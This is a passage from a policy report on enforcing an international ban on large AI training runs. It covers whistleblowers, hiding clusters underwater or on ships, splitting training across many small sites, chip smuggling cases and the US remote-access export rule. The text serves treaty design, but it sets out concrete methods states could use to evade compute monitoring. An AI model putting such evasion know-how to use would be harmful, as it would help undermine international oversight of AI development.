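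Inspectors who reach the right building can quickly count the chips, check what they are doing and install cameras to make sure that none leave. But somebody has to tell them where to go, and the host has to let them in. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) class satellite images and searches for undeclared sites as supplements, because a determined state could get around them even if inspectors carried them out well. They put more weight on employees who report the site or give it away in interviews, and on intelligence agencies' human sources.

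Large training projects involve many such people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom developers had listed publicly for three model families.

| Model | Core contributors | All listed contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 |

Most construction and maintenance workers are probably missing from these lists. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would have investigators interview cooling technicians and hardware sellers as well as AI researchers. A technician may not know what the chips are computing but will remember installing 10 MW of cooling in a building presented as a furniture warehouse.

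The number of people matters a great deal. Suppose that each person in the secret has a 0.5 percent chance of revealing it during the project, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − 0.995^n

If each person independently has a 0.5 percent chance of revealing the project, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent with 500 people and 22 percent with 50. The 0.5 percent is only an illustration, and independence is doubtful because all 500 may stay silent if a security service watches them and threatens their families. Baker and colleagues accept that a violator might use a small group of carefully vetted people, and they expect AI to reduce the number of engineers a project needs. Their counts come from models that companies built openly in 2023 and 2024, so a secret project could probably manage with far fewer people.

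But Baker and colleagues point out that an underground or disguised building would probably cost more and involve more accomplices than an ordinary one. Hiding a site from satellites therefore tends to increase the risk that an insider will reveal it. Intelligence agencies, unlike inspectors, can also work without the host's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects for forbidden nuclear work, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own efforts.

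### On the seabed

Putting a data center underwater could help an evader hide the building and get rid of its heat. Microsoft kept a steel capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from June 2018 to July 2020. Fewer than 1 percent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft attributed this to the nitrogen inside the capsule and to the absence of people who could bump into machines or disconnect the wrong cables. It formally ended the project in 2024. Highlander, a Chinese company, operates commercial capsules off the island of Hainan, each with about 400 servers.

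Teague and colleagues asked whether a country could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. They found that power and cooling were feasible. The cluster would need 150 to 200 MW, and undersea cables routinely carry several times that. The surrounding water would do most of the cooling, which on land requires chillers that make a site conspicuous. At an assumed 2 MW per capsule, the cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules, spread over roughly 2 to 9 hectares. No one has independently verified a fully submerged capsule that large. Microsoft's capsule drew 240 kW, and the cluster would need more than 600 capsules of that size.

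Repairs would be the main obstacle for a site on the seabed. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. A technician on land can unplug a faulty optical connector, clean it and put it back, but on the seabed the part would stay broken until a ship raised the capsule. Microsoft's low failure rate is only partly relevant, because its capsule had no AI chips and because Teague and colleagues expect the optical links between machines to fail as often in nitrogen as in air.

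The difficulty of repairs is a strong argument against a very long training run underwater, but a fairly weak one against a run that takes three days. Meta's figures work out to about one interruption per 2,100 chip-days. A cluster of 100,000 chips would therefore have about 140 interruptions in a run of 10^25 FLOP, which would take it about three days. Suppose, pessimistically, that each one permanently disabled a server with eight chips. The cluster would lose about 1 percent of its chips, and the operators could leave them broken. In a run of 10^26 FLOP, it would lose 11 percent, and in a run of 10^27, the losses would exceed the number of chips in the cluster. The real losses should be smaller, because some interruptions need only a restart.

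Once the capsules were in place, they would be hard to find. Satellites cannot see a steel cylinder 35 meters down. Teague and colleagues calculate that in most open coastal waters, currents would spread the heat until the surface warmed by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. In a calm lake, the surface might warm by 0.7 °C, or by about 2.4 °C in summer, when the water mixes less. Transformers give off a steady hum, but a listening buoy would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers to pick it up, which usually means entering the host country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at the same pitch.

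The best time to catch such a project would be during construction. Only about 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, which takes skills similar to those needed for large pressure-proof capsules. About 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. Most broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has stopped. Anyone watching the shipyards and these ships would have a good chance of noticing 100 capsules and a very large power cable leading to an empty stretch of seabed. After construction, repair ships would keep returning to the same place.

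This surveillance would miss a cluster completed before monitoring began, unless repair visits revealed it. Observers might also mistake a forbidden project for a commercial one if underwater data centers became common. Teague and colleagues still consider the seabed an unlikely choice, because a country could hide chips more cheaply on land, either underground or in what looks like an ordinary industrial building. Their estimates of heat and noise are rough, and many of their figures for existing capsules come from the companies that sell them. The comparison with land depends little on those figures, since no plausible correction would make repairs easier on the seabed than in a warehouse.

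### Floating data centers in 2026

HavenCo's founders once considered building their own land at sea. In 2026 several companies were trying to put AI chips on the water, mostly to avoid land and electricity shortages and neighbors' objections. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel is leading investment in an ocean data center* that Panthalassa, an American start-up, raised $140 million in a round led by the investor Peter Thiel. Its vessels drift without an anchor, make electricity from waves and communicate by satellite.

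The company's vessels have very little power for a training run. The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast* reported in early December 2026 that a 52-meter test vessel was about to go to sea. It had about 30 kilowatts of power, enough for about 30 H100s. The commercial version planned for 2027 should produce about 200 kilowatts. Fifty of those would match a 10 MW site, but they would have to exchange corrections to the model by satellite. Data Center Frontier's *Innovations in Offshore Data Centers* describes such a fleet as an unlikely choice for training the most advanced models and better suited to inference, where each vessel can answer questions on its own.

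A Scottish company, Mocean Energy, has similar plans. Its wave-powered test unit produced about 10 kilowatts. It now wants 500 kilowatts from each unit, with help from solar panels, and eventually clusters of up to 100 megawatts, which would take 200 units. Its chief executive said in TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* that the units would "basically be invisible", but he was talking about the view from land.

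Some floating data center designs are large enough for a forbidden training run. *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (Chernicoff, 2026) describes plans ranging from 30 MW barges to 200 MW concepts. Samsung intends to launch a floating data center by 2028 (Hale, *Samsung says it will launch a floating data center by 2028*, 2026). MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026) reports that a Japanese group led by the shipping company NYK would moor its data centers at existing quays, because power, communications and access remain difficult farther out. A barge at a quay is no harder to inspect than a building on shore, and the port's government can cut off its electricity. So far, the designs that could escape a coastal government are too small to train a large model, and at least one of the bigger designs would stay in port.

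### Whose law applies at sea

A platform at sea is rarely beyond every country's law. The coastal state's law applies within 12 nautical miles of shore, an area that has included Sealand since Britain extended its waters. On the high seas, a ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies. CCDCOE's *Law of the sea*, part of a legal guide from a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia, cites a 1927 judgment that no other state has authority over a ship there, except in special cases.

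A coastal state's exclusive economic zone lies between its territorial waters and the high seas, and can extend 200 nautical miles from shore. The state controls fixed installations there that serve an economic purpose, but has limited power over passing foreign ships. In a recent Finnish case, prosecutors charged officers of a tanker registered in the Cook Islands after undersea cables were cut in Finland's zone. The Helsinki District Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction, Lloyd's List reported. Two senior shipping lawyers told the publication that no other result had been possible, although the prosecutors appealed. A court that could not try people for allegedly damaging its own country's cables would have even more trouble claiming jurisdiction over a foreign ship that was training a model.

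Tom's Hardware's *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean* described a plan for barges full of AI chips outside national regulation, and questioned whether it was a business or a thought experiment. International Law Blog's *Floating Sovereign Tech Island Paradises* (2023) examined the barges' legal status. If they could navigate, alone or with other vessels' help, they might count as ships, and the country that registered them would have exclusive jurisdiction over them. If they could not, they would be artificial islands, for which the rules are much less developed. They would not become a country in either case, just as Sealand did not.

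Inspectors' access therefore depends on which country registers the ship and whether that country has joined the treaty. Nussbaum compared AI companies to shipowners who register in Panama or Liberia, and here the comparison would be literal. A treaty could require its members to let inspectors board any data-center ship under their flags, but a single registry outside the treaty could still shelter one. Sailing without a recognized flag would be worse for the developer, because a ship with no nationality has no government to object when another country's navy boards it. Registering in Sealand, for example, did not protect the American radio pirate.

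A voluntary international safety code for autonomous ships took effect on July 1, 2026. People monitor or steer these ships from control centers, which may be on land in another country. EJIL: Talk!'s *Access to the Logbook* (2026) argues that this makes it harder for flag states to meet their duty to control their ships. A flag state investigating a data center on a crewless ship would find nobody aboard to question, but the staff on land would be within reach of the authorities where they worked, as HavenCo's customers were.

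A ship with 10,000 chips would also depend on ports for spare parts, technicians and, unless it could generate electricity without it, fuel. Britain's 1967 ban on supplying pirate radio stations closed most of them, though Radio Caroline survived on supplies from abroad. A training ship would be harder to supply than a radio ship, which needs little more than fuel, food and records, because its replacement chips would be among the most closely watched in the world.

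## Experiments in training across many small sites

MaxiDed could lose servers without much harm because its merchants rented from hundreds of companies. A developer could similarly spread a forbidden training run across many small sites, each hard to recognize from above, if those sites could train one model together. Since 2023, several groups have publicly trained models across separate sites, though on a small scale by the standards of the leading companies.

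*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a study of the consequences for regulation, distinguishes training by a large company across several of its own data centers from training by a community over the internet. Companies already do the first. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters, according to the technical notes *multicluster training*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a 10,000 MW run could be spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Sites that large would be easy to see by satellite, so the experiments in training over the internet are more relevant to hiding AI training.

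### Why chips need fast links

In ordinary training, chips have to keep combining their corrections to the model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating each other several times a second. Large models also don't fit on one chip, so developers split them across several. These chips have to exchange partial results during each calculation, and one slow machine can hold up all the others.

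Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) write in *Agora* that links inside a server carry hundreds of gigabytes a second and links between servers carry tens of gigabytes. An ordinary internet connection carries hundreds of megabits a second, about a thousandth of the speed between servers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, as an example. Over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second, each update would take about eight days to exchange, so training, with some 235,000 updates, would last 5,000 years.

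### Letting each site work alone

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data. It trains alone for a fixed number of steps, then works out how far its parameters have moved. If θ is the shared model at the start of the round, θₘ is site m's version at the end, and there are M sites, the shared correction is

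Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

All the sites apply this average, usually with some momentum from earlier rounds, and start the next round from the same updated copy. With 500 steps per round, they communicate 500 times less often. Epoch AI reports that this reduced quality only slightly.

The loss grows with the number of sites, because each copy learns from different data and drifts away from the others. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training computation, so the developer needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. If that pattern continued far beyond the range of the original experiments, 100 sites would need about 2.5 times as much computation as one site, and 10,000 sites about six times.

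Researchers have also made the updates smaller. A site can round each number to a few bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes most of the waiting. A central program merges updates from whichever sites have sent them, and a site that breaks down can rejoin later.

### What the public runs achieved

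Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 14 machines with eight H100s each. The machines trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates, so the chips were busy 82 percent of the time. Consilience, a 2025 run by Nous Research, used a model four times as large. Its first published version scored 24 percent on MMLU, no better than guessing on a general-knowledge test with four choices per question. The amount of computation alone is therefore a poor guide to how capable the models from these runs were.

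Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, did much better (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). At most 20 sites contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s, the generation after the H100. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out in July 2023 after conventional training with almost twice the computation. Llama 2 did better on some other tests, and the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting up the training.

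Lidin and colleagues report that the sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then needed only 70 seconds to communicate, over links of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These figures are inconsistent. Each update was still about 2 gigabytes after 146-fold compression, and each site had to download updates from up to 19 others. That makes up to 37 gigabytes, which takes about ten minutes at 500 megabits a second. If Lidin and colleagues meant megabytes, the 70 seconds is plausible, but the links were eight times faster than stated. At the stated speed, the chips would have been busy about two-thirds of the time instead of 94.5 percent.

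Google had faster links and more control. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, the method averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training. Google's estimate that eight data centers would need 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198 comes from a simulation.

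Avraham and colleagues at the start-up Pluralis Research instead used mostly consumer graphics cards. From May 14 to June 23, 2026, their system trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters, split into seven slices, with each machine holding only one. The system processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster. Outsiders contributed 330 machines in total, but only about 60 at a time. Pluralis ran another 44 itself, including every machine that held the first or last slice.

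| Run | Parameters | Sites or machines at once | Link speed | Total FLOP | Reported cost of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | No figure | 6 × 10^22 | Chips idle 18% of the time |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | No figure | No figure | 2.9 × 10^23 | No figure |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 500 Mbit/s, as stated | 4.8 × 10^23 | Chips idle 5.5% of the time |
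| Google (2026) | 12 billion | 4 | 2 to 5 Gbit/s | No figure | 0.3 points on benchmarks |
| Pluralis (2026) | 8.6 billion | About 100 | At least 200 Mbit/s | 3.1 × 10^22 | 37% fewer tokens per unit of computing power |

The totals for Consilience and Covenant-72B are six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The last column mixes different kinds of efficiency loss. Idle time measures how long the chips waited, but not how much less the model learned from each token because its copies had drifted apart.

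### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-wide runs had used about a thousandth of the computation behind leading models such as Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI had released that July. Covenant-72B, which appeared the following March, falls within the range Epoch AI had given for those runs, so the ratio to Grok 4 was still about 1 to 1,000. Leading companies were probably using more computation by then, and if their largest runs had kept growing at the fivefold annual rate Epoch AI had found, the ratio was closer to 1 to 3,000. The Pluralis run in June was 15 times smaller than Covenant-72B, although its organizers had deliberately excluded most data-center chips.

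Even a modest conventional run can use more compute than Covenant-72B. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a model in August 2026 with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are used for each token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave December 1 as the expected end of the main phase. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the run was to use 11 Nvidia systems of 72 chips each for about three months and reach 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That would be nearly six times the compute used for Covenant-72B and almost three times the threshold in the strictest proposed ban.

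Marin's 792 chips are equivalent to about 2,000 H100s, far below the size that satellites can reliably recognize. An evader facing a limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore have little reason to split training across sites. Splitting becomes useful under the higher limits, where a single site big enough to finish in a reasonable time would be conspicuous.

### The comparison with reseller hosting

With the newer training methods, as with reseller hosting, an operation can continue after losing a site. In Google's simulations, the remaining sites kept training when others failed. A raid like the one on CyberBunker would therefore slow a training run without stopping it, though investigators might find a complete copy of the half-trained model, since every site in DiLoCo has one.

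But splitting a run across sites also makes it depend on network companies again. A single site can finish training after its upstream provider disconnects it. If a site in a distributed run is disconnected, it can continue alone for a while, but its work becomes less and less useful to the others. Covenant-72B's sites passed their updates through Cloudflare storage accounts, which Cloudflare could have closed. The Pluralis machines exchanged data directly, so a distributed run can do without a storage service, but its sites still need a working connection to each other.

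The sites also have to find and recognize each other, whereas MaxiDed's merchants could work without knowing about one another. In the Pluralis run, a gatekeeper program recorded every contributor's account and machines, and another program tracked which machines were active. Anyone who seized such records could identify the other sites, much as Dutch investigators identified MaxiDed's merchants. Even without the records, investigators could follow traffic from one site toward the rest, although encryption and relays could make this harder.

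The biggest difference is that AI servers are harder to replace. A MaxiDed customer could replace a lost machine for $146 a month, while a server with eight B200s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Under a treaty that tracked chips, inspectors would also expect to know where that server was.

### Whether small sites could become dangerous

Epoch AI found that internet-wide runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times as fast as leading companies' runs. If both rates held, internet-wide runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect this by 2030, because the organizers would struggle to gather enough chips. For comparison, it cites Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak speed, Folding@home could have done 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough to break two of the four proposed bans.

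A forbidden run could be dangerous without matching the largest training runs, because better algorithms could eventually let a network of small sites train a model as capable as today's best. Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 about two years and eight months after Llama 2 was released. If that lag held, internet-wide runs would match the open models of late 2026 by the second half of 2029. One pair of models is weak evidence for a forecast, but the possibility is serious enough to affect the design of a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as violations require less computation, the search for hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail.

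Changes in training methods could also make it easier to spread the work across small sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model toward the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference, which is easy to divide among sites. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect had more than 800 machines produce attempts, using four times as much computation as the machines that updated the model. INTELLECT-2 was trained from an existing model, so a developer using this method would still need a capable model to start from.

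The first argument against this danger is that spreading training across many sites doesn't reduce the number of chips needed. The 100,000 H100s that could reach 10^27 FLOP in nine and a half months would cost about $2.5 billion whether they were in one place or many. If they were spread over 100 sites and the losses followed Epoch AI's pattern, producing an equally good model would take almost two years, or 2.5 times as many chips to finish in the same time. Inspectors who tracked chips could notice such a large purchase even if the chips were split among many sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this tracking to keep working as sites get smaller.

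More sites also mean more people and purchases. If each site independently has a 1 percent chance of discovery during the run, the chance that investigators find at least one is about 10 percent with ten sites and 63 percent with 100. The true increase could be less steep, because a very small site might be less likely to be found than a larger one. But each site needs someone to install and repair the machines, which adds to the number of people who could expose the run. Finding one site would also give inspectors grounds to demand access to others.

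Chip tracking also has a gap, because Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialized AI chips and leave consumer graphics cards, which the Pluralis run largely relied on, for later research. At that run's pace, breaking even the strictest ban by reaching 10^24 FLOP would take more than three and a half years. Many more cards could do it sooner, so treaty negotiators would have to decide whether to monitor bulk purchases of cards that millions of people use for games.

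Declared data centers could also secretly contribute to a shared training run. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of, for example, 128 chips, so that the group could still answer users' questions but not exchange training updates. Compression makes this harder by shrinking the updates. Covenant-72B's uploads averaged only about 12 megabits a second per site. Sending 4,000 tokens of text a second takes about a hundredth of that, so a strict limit could still allow text but block training updates, though the margin will shrink if compression improves.

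On this evidence, tracking chips is a better defense against distributed training than looking for buildings. However, Koopmanschap and Barten thought a million chips might remain unaccounted for, and 100,000 H100s are only a tenth of that number.

### What open experiments can show about secret ones

The public runs are good evidence that the training methods work. Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, released the model and several intermediate versions, so outsiders can test them. The runs offer little evidence about whether such training could be kept secret, because their organizers wanted attention. Pluralis had a public dashboard and received requests to join from machines at 612 internet addresses. Covenant AI had at least 70 contributors and rewarded them through a blockchain.

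A government would avoid some of the difficulties these groups faced. It could use identical chips, staff every site with its own employees and connect the sites with fast private cables. It would not have to check strangers' work for sabotage, or cope with anything like the 607 departures that Pluralis recorded. The public runs may therefore have lost more efficiency than a well-funded violator would.

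A secret project also could not recruit volunteers, openly ask outside engineers for help or easily replace broken chips. When the Pluralis run lost many of the machines holding one slice of its model, the whole run slowed until other machines took over. A secret developer would need to keep spare chips at sites where extra deliveries and visitors might attract attention.

The experiments were also much smaller than a hidden run to train a leading model would be. Covenant-72B's 20 sites had the computing power of roughly 360 H100s, so a hidden network of 100,000 H100s would be more than 250 times as powerful. Google simulated failures among as many as 2.4 million chips, but its experiments on real chips used only thousands, at sites it controlled. It is still unknown whether 100 sites of 1,000 chips each could train a leading model without losing far more than Epoch AI's extrapolation suggests.

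## Smuggled chips and rented foreign data centers: the case record

A developer planning a forbidden training run would still have to obtain the chips, whether it used one site or many. Chinese AI companies have faced this problem since October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Some chips reached China through diversion, in which someone buys chips for a permitted customer and then sends them to a forbidden one. Other companies rented time over the internet on chips in third countries. Diversion was always illegal, while renting was largely lawful until November 2026.

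### Three smuggling prosecutions

In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people over chip shipments arranged from Florida. According to the indictment, the group used Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never handled any real estate, to buy chips from an electronics company in Alabama. Between October 2024 and January 2025, the group sent 400 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 of the newer H200s.

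In a much larger case in Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s over about eight months. More than $50 million of their funding came from China. Prosecutors alleged that others in the same network used straw buyers, who claimed the chips were for permitted customers. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan, and the shipping papers described the chips as ordinary computer parts.

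The third case concerns servers made by the American company Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the company, including one of its founders, but did not charge the company. They alleged that a firm in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China in a few weeks of spring 2025, repacked in unmarked boxes. The group allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

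The smugglers in all three cases put more effort into hiding the customer than into hiding the chips, much as sanctioned bulletproof hosts moved their addresses to front companies. Treaty inspectors would have to switch machines on or check their serial numbers as well as count them, because a count alone would not expose dummy servers like these.

These cases cannot show how often smugglers succeed, because they include only schemes that were detected. They probably also overrepresent schemes with people or warehouses in the United States, where American agents can make arrests and seize goods. When prosecutors announced the charges, they described the routes in detail but said little about what had first alerted investigators, which is what treaty inspectors would most need to know.

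### How many chips got through

In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their central estimate was 140,000.

A more recent estimate is far higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. At 1 to 1.5 kW per H100, that is equivalent to 1 to 1.5 million H100s. The total appears to cover several years, so it does not contradict the earlier figure for 2024 alone. The article comes from SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells supply-chain data, and much of the evidence behind the total is private.

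The public part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country that made it, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. Most of the gap could therefore be lawful trade in ordinary servers. But Nanos and colleagues calculated that the shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far too much for an ordinary server. They put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

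If each unit was a $400,000 server with eight current Nvidia chips, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips, with the computing power of roughly 500,000 H100s. The true number could be lower, because trade statistics do not separate licensed servers from smuggled ones, and the average price jumped in 2026, the year the United States began to consider licenses for selling H200s to China. Nanos and colleagues call their public sources "infallible", which is too strong for data that need this much interpretation.

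Smuggled chips in China probably amount to between 500,000 and 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the public evidence is better for the lower end. Some of them may be among the chips whose owners Epoch AI could not name. Even 1 percent of the higher figure would supply a site with 15,000 H100s. But the chips reached many buyers through many dealers, so the total does not show that one buyer could gather that many unnoticed.

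### Renting instead of smuggling

Export rules apply to goods that cross a border, and no chip crosses one when an engineer in Beijing logs in to a server in Malaysia. Before November 2026, a Chinese company generally needed an American license to own advanced chips abroad, but it could rent them from a local company that had bought them lawfully.

In this arrangement, a cloud company in a place such as the Malaysian state of Johor bought Nvidia servers and installed them in a data center. A Chinese developer leased them for months or years, supplied its training data and took the finished model home. The developer did not need a fast connection to the servers. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* described four Chinese engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur with 15 hard drives of training data each, to use servers their company had rented there.

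By late 2026, large Malaysian data centers had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to another *Journal* report that Parekh (2026) summarizes in *AI*. Parekh argues that Washington had mostly chosen this system, for good reasons. Keeping the chips in Malaysia left the United States with some control, because the data centers' owners wanted to buy more chips.

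Renting and smuggling are not always easy to tell apart. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of both. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes him as writing that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips, and had used other GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Buying the servers would have broken the export rules. It is less clear whether using the chips in Thailand would have, and the word "likely" suggests that Kratsios was not certain what Moonshot had done with them. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation.

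The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is even less clear. American officials began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion that it was passing Nvidia chips to buyers in China. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that they asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies it would not supply. American and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive.

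On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. American companies now need a license to supply them, which the department is likely to refuse (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). The department cited a "significant risk" that the seven are or might become involved in diversion, but did not accuse them of having diverted anything (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). One of them, Apex, belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which said that Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips and that it would fight the listing (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026). Another, Speedmatrix, reportedly ran Nvidia chips in Johor on Alibaba's behalf, which may have been ordinary renting if the chips stayed there.

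The investigation led to a listing after about two years, and both countries' inquiries were still open afterward. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed some 17 months before the government acted, which could prevent new purchases but not recover the chips Megaspeed already had.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

The United States then moved to restrict renting as well. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, took effect on November 19. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data center now needs a license if they know the data center will give significant computing power to a Chinese company. The rule also covers customers from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, and foreign subsidiaries of companies based in any of these places.

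The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data center takes on such a customer later, its operator needs a license. Operators that were serving Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an American law firm's guide, gives the threshold for a significant amount as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

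12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At the useful speed assumed for the treaty proposals, 760 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in 38 days and 10^25 in a little over a year. A customer could stay within the American limit and still break the two strictest proposed bans. That limit is designed to slow the training of leading Chinese models, but a treaty with a low compute threshold would have to monitor much smaller customers.

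A customer cannot avoid the rule just by renting 700 chips at each of several sites, because the limit applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share work and copy data as a unified whole. This could cover distributed training at one company's sites. It is less clear whether the rule would apply if a developer rented from several unrelated companies and connected the sites with its own software, because the duty depends on what each supplier knows.

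Under American export law, suppliers cannot protect themselves by avoiding the facts. The law counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and officials can infer that knowledge from deliberate avoidance. CyberBunker's policy of not asking questions helped its staff in court, but under this rule the same policy would be evidence against a data center. Data centers and chip exporters must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

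One exception may be hard to police. Chinese online retailers and social media companies can still rent chips without a license if they use them for systems that recommend products or videos. The same chips could train a language model at night. A data center that relied on the exception would have to verify who its customer was and monitor how the customer used the chips.

The rule also puts pressure on host countries. Most companies now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on the chips they can buy.

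China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on November 17, two days before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Unlike a treaty member, China never agreed to the limits in the American export controls. It has little reason to help enforce them, so buyers inside China need not hide from their own police. If China joined a treaty on AI training, its customs officers and police could look for forbidden chips, and smuggling might become much harder. A country that stayed outside the treaty could still behave as China does now.

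American policy also changes quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November rule formally abolished it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption against selling H200s to China with case-by-case review. Hsu had pleaded guilty to smuggling the same chip three months earlier. Some buyers may have stockpiled chips in case the rules tightened, and others may have waited for them to loosen. Buyers would have less reason to do either under a stable treaty.

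### What the rule did to Moonshot

Moonshot reacted within days by abandoning a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, at a data center in Indonesia, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Renting a B300, one of the Blackwell chips, cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October. At that price, $150 million would have rented about 2,200 chips for a year, or roughly 5,000 H100-equivalents. A large customer would probably have got a discount, and so more chips.

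Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the company expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This forecast comes from anonymous sources and assumes a complete loss of access, which had not happened by early December. Moonshot could also gain from either exaggerating the damage or playing it down.

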